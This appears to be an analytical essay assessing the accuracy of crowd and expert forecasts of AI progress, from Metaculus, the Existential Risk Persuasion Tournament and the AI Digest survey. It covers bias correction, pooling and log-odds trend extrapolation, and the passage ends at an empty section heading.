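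The MMLU page also reports a peer score, which compares a forecast with those of other users over the life of the question. The community scored 26.3, and any score above zero means that it beat the average forecaster, so this is better evidence that pooling helped.

### The wider record on AI questions

The largest published test of Metaculus on AI covers far more than these two benchmarks, which are too few to show much about a crowd's accuracy. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament, with prizes, of 111 questions on benchmarks, computing power, publications and the economy. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of these by Javier Prieto, who used the old Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, as it stood when each question closed. Most questions closed between four months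 and two years before their deadlines, when the answers were still unknown.

Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions combined. The results were spread across the percentiles of the forecasts about as evenly as they should be. But errors in opposite directions offset each other, and these show up in the average percentile at which the results landed. That average would be about 50 for an unbiased crowd, and a higher number means progress was faster than the crowd expected.

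| Type of question | Number | Average percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 |
| Number of publications | 17 | 23 |

Metaculus underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Its economic forecasts were also somewhat high, but chance could explain that. This pattern may mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag. Prieto is wary of that interpretation, and some of the details support him. The two worst misses on computing power were forecasts of graphics card performance per dollar. For January 2022, the median forecast was 69 points per dollar and the result was 23, but this came after supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up prices, so the miss is weak evidence about AI.

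The average log score was 0.701, where a flat forecast scores 0, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. The comparison is a little unfair, because forecasting a year or two ahead is harder than forecasting a week ahead. Forecasts on an earlier set of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, did much better, averaging 1.766 on 11 numeric questions. Those forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts.

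About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability. Even a perfect forecaster would not always do so. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 lower probabilities than a flat forecast does. One of those totals comes up a third of the time, and the flat forecast then does better.

Forecasts did not score better on questions with more forecasters. Each question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, and averaging 25 forecasts probably already gives most of the benefit of averaging.

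Other analyses of Metaculus differ on the direction of its bias. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (July 2021) found weak evidence, from 64 resolved questions, that the community had expected too much progress. It used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. A March 2023 analysis found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on AI questions than on its questions overall, and did worst where the forecast changed often but the changes were uninformative.

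In reply, Metaculus analysed all 152 of its resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive guessing but were less accurate than its average across all topics. Its Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On numeric questions, it reported 0.096 on a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. A flat forecast would average 0.167 if results were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so the numeric forecasts, which include those on benchmark scores, improved more on naive guessing than the yes/no forecasts did.

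### Correcting a crowd for its past errors

If Metaculus has been too low on benchmarks, a forecaster could raise its median by its average past error before combining it with other forecasts. Whether this helps depends on how well the forecaster can measure the bias.

If the crowd's forecasts are too low by b points on average, and its errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error without a correction is b² + s². Estimating the bias from n past questions and adding the estimate to the next forecast removes the bias, but the estimate is itself uncertain, so the expected squared error becomes s² + s²/n. The correction therefore helps only if b is larger than s/√n.

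With a bias of 3 points and a scatter of 8, four past questions are too few, because s/√n is 4. Sixteen are enough, because it falls to 2. A partial correction is safer than a full one, and the best fraction of the estimated bias to add is

b² / (b² + s²/n),

which is 36% with four questions and 69% with sixteen.

Metaculus's six July 2022 medians for MATH and MMLU were too low by two or three points on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of about five points. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be about two points, which makes the case for a correction marginal, and they are far from independent. Even if the true bias were 2.5 points, the best correction would be only about 1.5 points.

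Correcting each benchmark separately would have been worse. The MATH median for 2023 was 4.4 points too high, and subtracting that error would have lowered the 2024 forecast from 83% to 78.6%, further from the actual result of 91.1%. On MMLU, adding the 3.4-point miss would have raised the 2025 forecast from 93% to 96.4%, which was too high.

The tournament data allow a better test because Metaculus users forecast many of the same benchmarks for three different dates. The table leaves out two questions about the video game Montezuma's Revenge because their answers were at the very bottom of the allowed range.

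| Deadline | Time from closing to deadline | Questions | Average percentile of the result | Results beyond the upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4 to 9 months | 11 | 77 | 7 |
| January 2022 | about a year | 9 | 73 | 5 |
| February 2023 | about 22 months | 10 | 52 | 3 |

In June 2021, the data would have shown a large bias toward predicting slow progress. A forecaster could have corrected for it by using the crowd's 75th percentile (counting toward faster progress) as her median. This beats the crowd's own median on six of nine questions for January 2022, but on only four of ten for February 2023. The samples are small, but the bias in the short forecasts had disappeared from the long ones.

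The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94% on all three dates. The crowd's median forecasts were 90.74%, 91.05% and 91.85%, so the first was slightly too low and the other two were too high. Raising the later forecasts to correct for the first miss would have made both worse.

The likely cause is that forecasters handle short and long periods differently. When a deadline is a few months away and there has been no recent progress, they predict no change. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, half of the crowd's probability for June 2021 lay between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the record at the time. A paper beat that record about a month after the question closed, and the result was 58.7. For deadlines two years away, forecasters allowed for more progress, and for too much on some aging benchmarks.

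Widening the forecast range would deal with this better than raising the forecast. Of the 69 tournament results, 22 fell outside the middle 80% of the forecast, when about 14 should have. A wider range helps whether the next result is unexpectedly high or low.

Newer results are also evidence against a fixed upward correction. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, the median on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was 1.25 and the best score was 1.13. Raising either forecast because Metaculus is "always too low on benchmarks" would have increased its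 error. Only 15 people had answered the FrontierMath question and 12 the RE-Bench question, so they are weaker evidence about Metaculus than the tournament is. Metaculus' last estimate for FrontierMath had also come down to 42.4%.

Forecasters also read about their past mistakes and can correct for them. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to 2023, but he thought forecasters had probably become more bullish since, as he had. If so, adjusting their newer forecasts for the old errors would correct for those errors twice.

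A forecaster who still wants a correction should decide which forecasts need it. If she corrects only the crowd's median, her combined forecast rises by the correction times the crowd's weight, so a three-point correction with a weight of two-thirds adds two points. Correcting only the crowd's median makes sense if her own forecasts have been about right. If they have been too low by the same amount as the crowd's, she should combine the forecasts first and then add the full three points.

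## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: crowd medians against trend lines

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supplied two of the groups that Steinhardt ranked behind Metaculus. Its organizers later compared the participants' median forecasts with two simple algorithms, and the medians didn't beat the one that extended the current trend. But the comparison covered many subjects, and AI was an unusual one.

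The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. The tournament had 59 questions, some extending as far as 2100.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. Each team also wrote up the strongest argument for its median and the arguments for a higher or lower forecast.

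Some prizes were for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Others, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, were meant to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organizers also paid people for correctly guessing what others would forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that past experiments have validated this method, called reciprocal scoring, but it doesn't reward people for noticing something that everyone else has missed.

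### What the median gained

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The tournament had 172 questions, counting each part separately. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

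The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, that is equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The improvement was also more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so taking a median mattered much more on these questions than choosing the right kind of forecaster.

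The two simple algorithms were a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, and a trend forecast, which assumes that the recent change will continue. If a quantity has risen from 100 to 110 in the past two years, the no-change forecast for two years from now is 110 and the trend forecast is 120. Individual participants failed to beat either algorithm. Their median forecast did slightly better than the no-change forecast, though the evidence for this is weak, and there was no sign that it beat the trend forecast.

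One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, while an algorithm that assigned 0% gets a perfect 0. The algorithm scores better 98% of the time, even though 2% was the right forecast. With ten unrelated questions like this, there is an 82% chance that it scores better on all ten. But when one of these events does happen, an algorithm that assigned it 0% gets the worst possible score.

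The other reason is that many of the quantities changed slowly. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The industry was already tiny in 2022, so assuming it would stay tiny would have been more accurate than either median.

The crowd median can still improve a forecast even if it doesn't beat the trend line. If the two are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the typical error by 13%. A forecaster who has both should usually combine them, unless she has reason to think that one is much worse on the kind of question she faces.

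### The AI questions

AI progressed faster than both groups expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on four questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level on it in July 2025.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
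|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three test scores, these are probably the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, because the chance of any exact score is almost zero. If so, the MATH result was at the experts' 79th percentile and the superforecasters' 91st, and the experts' forecasts for the three tests look somewhat low but not unreasonable. Both groups did badly on the Olympiad, with Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95.

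Since the two groups were equally accurate overall, the superforecasters must have been more accurate than the experts on other topics. One was climate technology, where they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on all four AI questions and both climate ones. This helped them where progress was slow and hurt them on AI, so their overall record is a poor guide to how much weight to give their forecasts on a benchmark question.

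The algorithms' overall success is just as poor a guide to how they would do on AI. The table shows what simple versions of them would have forecast, just before and just after the Minerva paper of mid-2022, for MATH and MMLU at the end of 2024. The trend lines are in log odds, and the one for MMLU runs through the scores Steinhardt used for July 2020 and March 2022.

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | MATH | MMLU |
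|---|---|---|
| No change, before Minerva | 7% | 67.5% |
| No change, after Minerva | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend, before Minerva | 7% | 91% |
| Trend, after Minerva | 99.3% | 91% |
| Result | 94.8% | about 90% |

A forecast of no change does terribly on both benchmarks. The trend line does very well on MMLU, where scores had risen fairly steadily, but its accuracy on MATH depends entirely on when it is drawn. A line drawn before Minerva's release misses by almost 88 points, while one drawn a few days later misses by less than five. Using log odds also helps, because in plain percentages both lines would have passed 100% by the target date.

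Both algorithms would have failed on the Olympiad question. No AI system had won gold by 2022, so there was no trend to extend, and a forecast of "no gold" would have received the worst possible Brier score. QuALITY, released only in late 2021, also had little history. A trend line drawn after Minerva would probably have beaten the tournament's medians on the two older benchmarks, but it would not have been a better method for AI questions in general.

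The MATH question also shows how combining the crowd median with the trend line could affect accuracy. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, which was too low, and the trend after Minerva was too high. Their plain average is just under 90%, about as far from the result as the trend alone. Averaging them in log odds gives 96%, which is closer than either forecast alone. This is only one question, and the log-odds average did well because the two errors were in opposite directions.

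Training costs are another case where the participants expected slower growth than people who study the trend. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends. Epoch's range for yearly growth in spending was 34% to 91.4%, while the superforecasters' was 6.4% to 11% and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. At the top of the experts' range, spending takes almost four years to double, while at the bottom of Epoch's it takes less than two and a half. By 2023, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, already above the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024.

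### When everyone makes the same mistake

In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the top MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The record passed 90%. Most of them seem to have reasoned from the record before Minerva, which came out close to the forecast deadline.

Taking the median could not have fixed this, because the median can reach the right answer only if about half the forecasters are at or above it, and here almost nobody was close. Suppose all the forecasters miss something that makes their forecasts 40 points too low, and their individual errors add a scatter of 15 points. One forecaster typically misses by 43 points, and the median of 89 forecasters still misses by 40. If the shared error is only 5 points, taking the median reduces the typical miss from 16 points to a little over 5. The median can therefore do very well over 38 questions but barely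 improve on a typical forecaster on the one question that surprises everybody.

New information did more than averaging to correct the mistake. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably by the final stage, after Minerva, and at least one participant cited Hypermind's miss on MATH as a warning against underestimating progress. But in their final forecasts, the superforecasters still gave the eventual result less than a one-in-ten chance.

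The AI experts had avoided such low forecasts in the first stage, perhaps because some of them had heard about Minerva before they submitted rather than because they had better judgment. If so, adding a few of them to a superforecaster group would have helped mainly by bringing in that news, and the combined group's median could still have failed to reflect it.

### Why discussion changed so little

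The organizers hoped that experts and superforecasters would move closer together after hearing each other's arguments, but on the long-run risks they mostly didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports final medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters on a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The organizers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

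Pooling the two extinction medians gives 3.5% with the arithmetic mean and 2.5% with the geometric mean of odds. Past accuracy doesn't help in choosing weights, because participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of long-run risk than the other.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the format and the participants' limited knowledge in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. The organizers asked people to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

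McCluskey also found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement that had ended in disappointment. He struggled to get them to look closely at why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, and the man decided the problem might be solvable.

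His complaint about expertise is hard to generalize, because he saw only a small part of the tournament, and its participants did include AI researchers with good publication records. Other participants' explanations support his complaint about the format. One said that by the time the groups merged, months into the tournament, people were tired and nobody had to post in the discussions. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and wanted calls instead. Someone else said that only about a third of his group took part at all. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

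Suspicion of hype explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the three AI benchmarks in 2030, so they could agree on future scores while disagreeing about what those scores would mean. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk also did not depend mainly on doubting that human-level AI would arrive. Their median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and it rose only to 1% when the organizers asked them to assume human-level AI by 2070. The experts' median without that assumption was 3%.

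The organizers later suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They found that participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This fits the agreement on benchmarks, where a bad forecast would become embarrassing within a few years. But the discussion was so thin that its failure is weak evidence that better discussion would fail too.

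Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he thought the tournament could justify 5% at most. He moved to between 20% and 25%, which implies a weight on the crowd of 0.29 to 0.46. He said he didn't move further mainly because the arguments described in McCluskey's account seemed weak to him. Weak arguments are a better reason to discount a crowd than confidence in one's own view, but Alexander was relying on one participant's description of what the others believed.

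## The AI Digest survey for 2025: medians on five benchmarks

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey in which anyone could forecast the end-of-2025 values of five benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and a few other indicators. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Their outlook was nearly the opposite of that of the superforecasters in the tournament two years earlier, many of whom thought recent AI progress was hype.

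Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results a year later, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

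The organizers took each person's median forecast and then the median of those. This method doesn't account for how confident each person was. It also weights forecasts from early December and late January equally, whereas Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
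| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(RE-Bench has no percentage scale. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so a system can go above 1.)

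The median forecasts typically missed the four percentage results by 12 points, whereas repeating the starting scores would typically have missed by 41. About a third of respondents also gave 80% ranges for the benchmarks, and 81% of those ranges contained the result, very close to the intended 80%.

Some of the results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven problems, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

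The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, points out in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that respondents were about right on the benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. It says this would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmark scores as well as those who expected it sooner, so we can't use that accuracy to judge which group has the better date.

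### How o3 split the respondents

On 20 December 2024, nearly three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

The first group's median forecast for FrontierMath was roughly 10%, which o3 had already passed a year before the deadline. The second group's was roughly 50%. The median of all forecasts was 40%, which came within a point of the result by luck, since the first group was about 30 points too low and the second about 10 points too high. Dropping outdated forecasts is normally good practice, but here it would have made the median less accurate.

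The later group also had a misleading starting point. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's measurements, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

### The reasons people gave

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many said the problems were hard, but did not extend the existing trend or estimate how the difficulty would affect the score. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests looks dangerous and invites scrutiny. But Anthropic did publish a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 problems the company ran, the 82% in the table.

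An outdated record could account for nearly half of the 20-point error. The organizers told respondents that the record was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that score while the survey was running. Going from 35% to the forecast of 62% is a gain of 1.11 in log odds. The same gain from 45% gives 71%, which is 9 points higher.

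OSWorld forecasts went wrong in a similar way to the Cybench forecasts that were based on the tasks' difficulty. Pessimists thought the tasks required interpreting screens, which language models were bad at, but much of the benchmark turned out to be doable without looking at a screen. Optimists, who treated the tasks as engineering problems that more staff time would solve, were closer to the actual result.

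On SWE-bench Verified, respondents mostly expected recent progress to continue. Some argued that its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, and others that laboratories trained models specifically for it. Some pointed out that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. These arguments led respondents to forecast scores near 90%, where flawed questions might prevent further progress.

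Epoch AI's analyst finds all of these arguments broadly right and is a little puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. This is less puzzling given his own figure that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark, so a score of 88% would have required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined. Saturation arguments seem to work well for predicting that a score will rise fast, but less well for predicting where it will stop.

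### Adding a trend line to the medians

Cybench is a weak test of whether averaging the crowd's forecast with a trend line improves accuracy. The survey median was 62% and the result was 82%, so almost any trend line would have helped. Averaging 62% with any higher number up to 100% gives at most 81%, which is closer to the result. SWE-bench Verified is a stricter test. The median was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so averaging would have helped only if the trend line gave a number between about 60% and 88%.

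The simplest trend line for each benchmark runs through two records from late 2024. On Cybench, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in late October scored 35%, and o1, released about six weeks later, scored 45%. In log odds, the score rose from −0.62 to −0.20. If it continued to rise at that pace for nearly thirteen more months, it would reach 3.5, or 97%.

On SWE-bench Verified the record rose from 55% to 62% during December, or from 0.20 to 0.49 in log odds. If that counts as one month's progress, twelve more months reach 3.96, or 98%. (This leaves out o3's 71.7%, which the organizers disallowed because OpenAI had given the model five attempts at each problem. Including it would make the line steeper still.)

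| | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 62% | 88% |
| Trend line | 97% | 98% |
| Plain average of the two | 80% | 93% |
| Average in log odds | 88% | 95% |
| Result | 82% | 80.9% |

On Cybench, combining the survey median with the trend would have been far better than using the survey median alone, but on SWE-bench Verified it would have been clearly worse. Across both benchmarks, the survey median is typically off by 15 points and the trend by 16, while their plain average is off by 9 and their log-odds average by 11. Averaging does better overall only because the two Cybench errors were in opposite directions. On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were too high, and giving the trend any positive weight could not have helped.

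Allowing for flawed problems doesn't fix the SWE-bench forecast. Separate analyses estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, so a sensible forecaster would cap the trend at 90% to 95%. The average would still be at least 89%.

The trend line's main weakness is that it projects a few weeks of progress over a whole year. By May 2025 the SWE-bench record had reached 70%, rising much more slowly than it had in December. A straight line in log odds through all three scores gives 85% for the end of the year. Averaging that with the survey median gives just under 87%, about a point closer to the actual result than the median alone. Waiting five months would have improved the trend line more than any choice of averaging rule.

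In February 2025, Metaculus also showed medians for the same questions, from groups of 8 to 15 people: 70.3% on Cybench, 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 70.8% on OSWorld and 65.7% on FrontierMath. All four were higher than the survey's medians, which made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld and less accurate on the other two. Over these four benchmarks, the survey's medians typically missed by 12.3 points and Metaculus's by 14.5. Averaging the two sets of medians would have cut the typical miss to 11.3 points, a small gain from adding a second crowd with much the same information.

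### Revenue and the other indicators

The respondents did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained it. The eight people who answered on Metaculus were about as far off, with a median of $16.3 billion.

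Confusing annualized revenue with the year's total probably doesn't explain this, since only two of 33 written explanations were clearly about the full year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, says on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question that way. But she thinks she got her forecast of about $17 billion by multiplying the organizers' starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading made no difference.

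An outdated starting figure mattered, as on Cybench. The organizers gave $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion.

The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents reasonably assumed that revenue would keep growing at its past rate of two to three times a year. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024. Tripling again from the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

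A more careful extrapolation would have come closer. The survey's notes list OpenAI at $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, a 2.25-fold increase in eight months. At that rate, it would reach $18.2 billion in December 2025. Anthropic had gone from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and another year at that pace gives $6.3 billion. Adding xAI at an unchanged $0.1 billion brings the total to about $25 billion. Treating the companies separately helps because the fastest-growing one makes up more of the total each year. This method is easy to find in hindsight, though, and its total is still more than $5 billion too low.

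Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three increases happened, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The 30% forecast accounts for most of that score. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent new threats, but OpenAI's threshold also covered giving novices meaningful help.

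That last result depended on a judgment call. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the organizers wrote in May that they couldn't resolve the question, but they later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the Brier score is 0.14, which is fairly good.

Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

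### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again and closed it on 25 January 2026. They kept questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and added "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. One benchmark question uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, so it depends less on the quirks of any one test.

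Manifold opened play-money markets on the same questions. Its traders are a different group from the survey's respondents, and they can keep updating after the survey has closed. In March, prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172, which rose to about 174 by April. Cotra had forecast 169 in January. She started from a record of 154 and a recent pace of 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was close to a plain trend extrapolation.

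Cotra expected an index of 169 to go with a FrontierMath score of about 80%. AI systems had reached 94% by September, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Cotra's forecast for software tasks fell behind even sooner. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The highest estimate in January was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, which implies doubling about every five months. By early March she thought this was clearly too low. That month, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the doubling time at about four months.

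In August she reviewed her ten predictions about specific tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Making videos and planning events were roughly on schedule, though no AI was yet known to have organized a wedding.

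Revenue has again grown quickly. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $110 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August.

The uplift question may be the hardest to score, because the result could depend more on the choice of source than on the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey from April, in which staff estimated an average speed-up of four times, and a METR study that measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

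## FrontierMath through 2026: choosing and averaging trend lines

The 2025 survey's median forecast for FrontierMath came within a point of the record, 40.7%. A forecaster extending the trend from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 would first have had to choose where it starts. The best score was 2% when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in late 2024, and OpenAI reported 24% for o3 about a month later. Both dates are roughly a year before the end of 2025, so extending the trend from either one means adding the gain since that date again.

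| Start of the trend | Straight line | Line in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, o3 | 57% | 60% |

The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd notes in his October review of recent forecasts. The log-odds line from 2% seems clearly the most accurate when judged by that score, but Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June, and on the original problems the lines from o3 would probably have been the most accurate.

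### Straight lines and S-curves

The straight line from 2% adds the year's gain of 38.7 points to 40.7%. This method is reasonable in the middle of the scale, but a second year at that pace would give 118%. Near zero, its forecasts tend to be too low. If the record doubles from 1% to 2%, for example, a straight line gives only 3% for the next step.

Benchmark scores more often follow an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top. The simplest S-curve becomes a straight line when the scores are converted to log odds. A score of 2% converts to −3.89 and 40.7% to −0.38, a gain of 3.52. Adding the same gain again gives 3.14, which converts back to 96%. With more than two scores, she would fit the line through all of them by least squares.

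Todd says he made his early forecasts without fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. In log odds, the three steps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20, so his rule is about right for low scores. It can't work for scores above 50%, which can't double.

Log odds are sensitive to small differences in scores near zero. The starting score of 2% represents six of 300 problems. The forecast would have been 98% with a starting score of 1%, and 92% with a starting score of 4%. A score of exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity, so no line can start there. Near 100%, faulty problems can stop a score from rising however good the systems get.

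The best way to put a range around a trend line is to check how far the same method would have missed in the past. The forecaster sets aside the last year of data, fits the line to the rest, and records the miss in log odds. She repeats this for other dates or other benchmarks and uses the typical miss as the standard deviation. The two-point lines for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified missed by 2.0 and 2.5, but they relied on only a few weeks of progress. A line fitted to a full year of data should be more reliable, so this example assumes a typical miss of 1. The range is then 35% to 80% for the forecast of 60% and 90% to 98% for the forecast of 96%, each with about a two-thirds chance of containing the result.

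A statistics program also prints a confidence interval for the slope. That interval is usually too narrow for a forecast, because it covers error in measuring the past trend but not the chance that the trend will change.

### Why the starting point mattered more than the average

The forecaster could also have pooled all four lines. Their forecasts have a median of 70%, a mean of 73% and a log-odds average of 79%, so the choice of pooling rule changes the result by up to nine points. The starting value matters more: changing it from 2% to 24% lowers the straight line's forecast by 22 points and the log-odds line's by 36.

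When the past and future periods are equally long, the straight-line forecast is twice the latest score minus the starting score, so raising the starting score by one point lowers the forecast by one point. An average of several forecasts always falls between the lowest and highest of them.

Forecasts that use o3 also depend on the score and date chosen for it. Using Epoch AI's 18.7% in place of OpenAI's 24% raises the two forecasts to 63% and 67%. Dating Epoch AI's score to o3's public release in April 2025 makes the trend steeper and raises the forecasts further, to 72% and 76%.

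The first jump may have been easy, because the 2% came from models not built to reason at length, on a benchmark that had only just appeared. That is a reason to start the trend line after the jump. But starting there means assuming that the following year will have no similar jump, and AI progress has had several. With the information available at the end of 2025, giving some weight to both starting points seems better than choosing one.

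### The corrected problems

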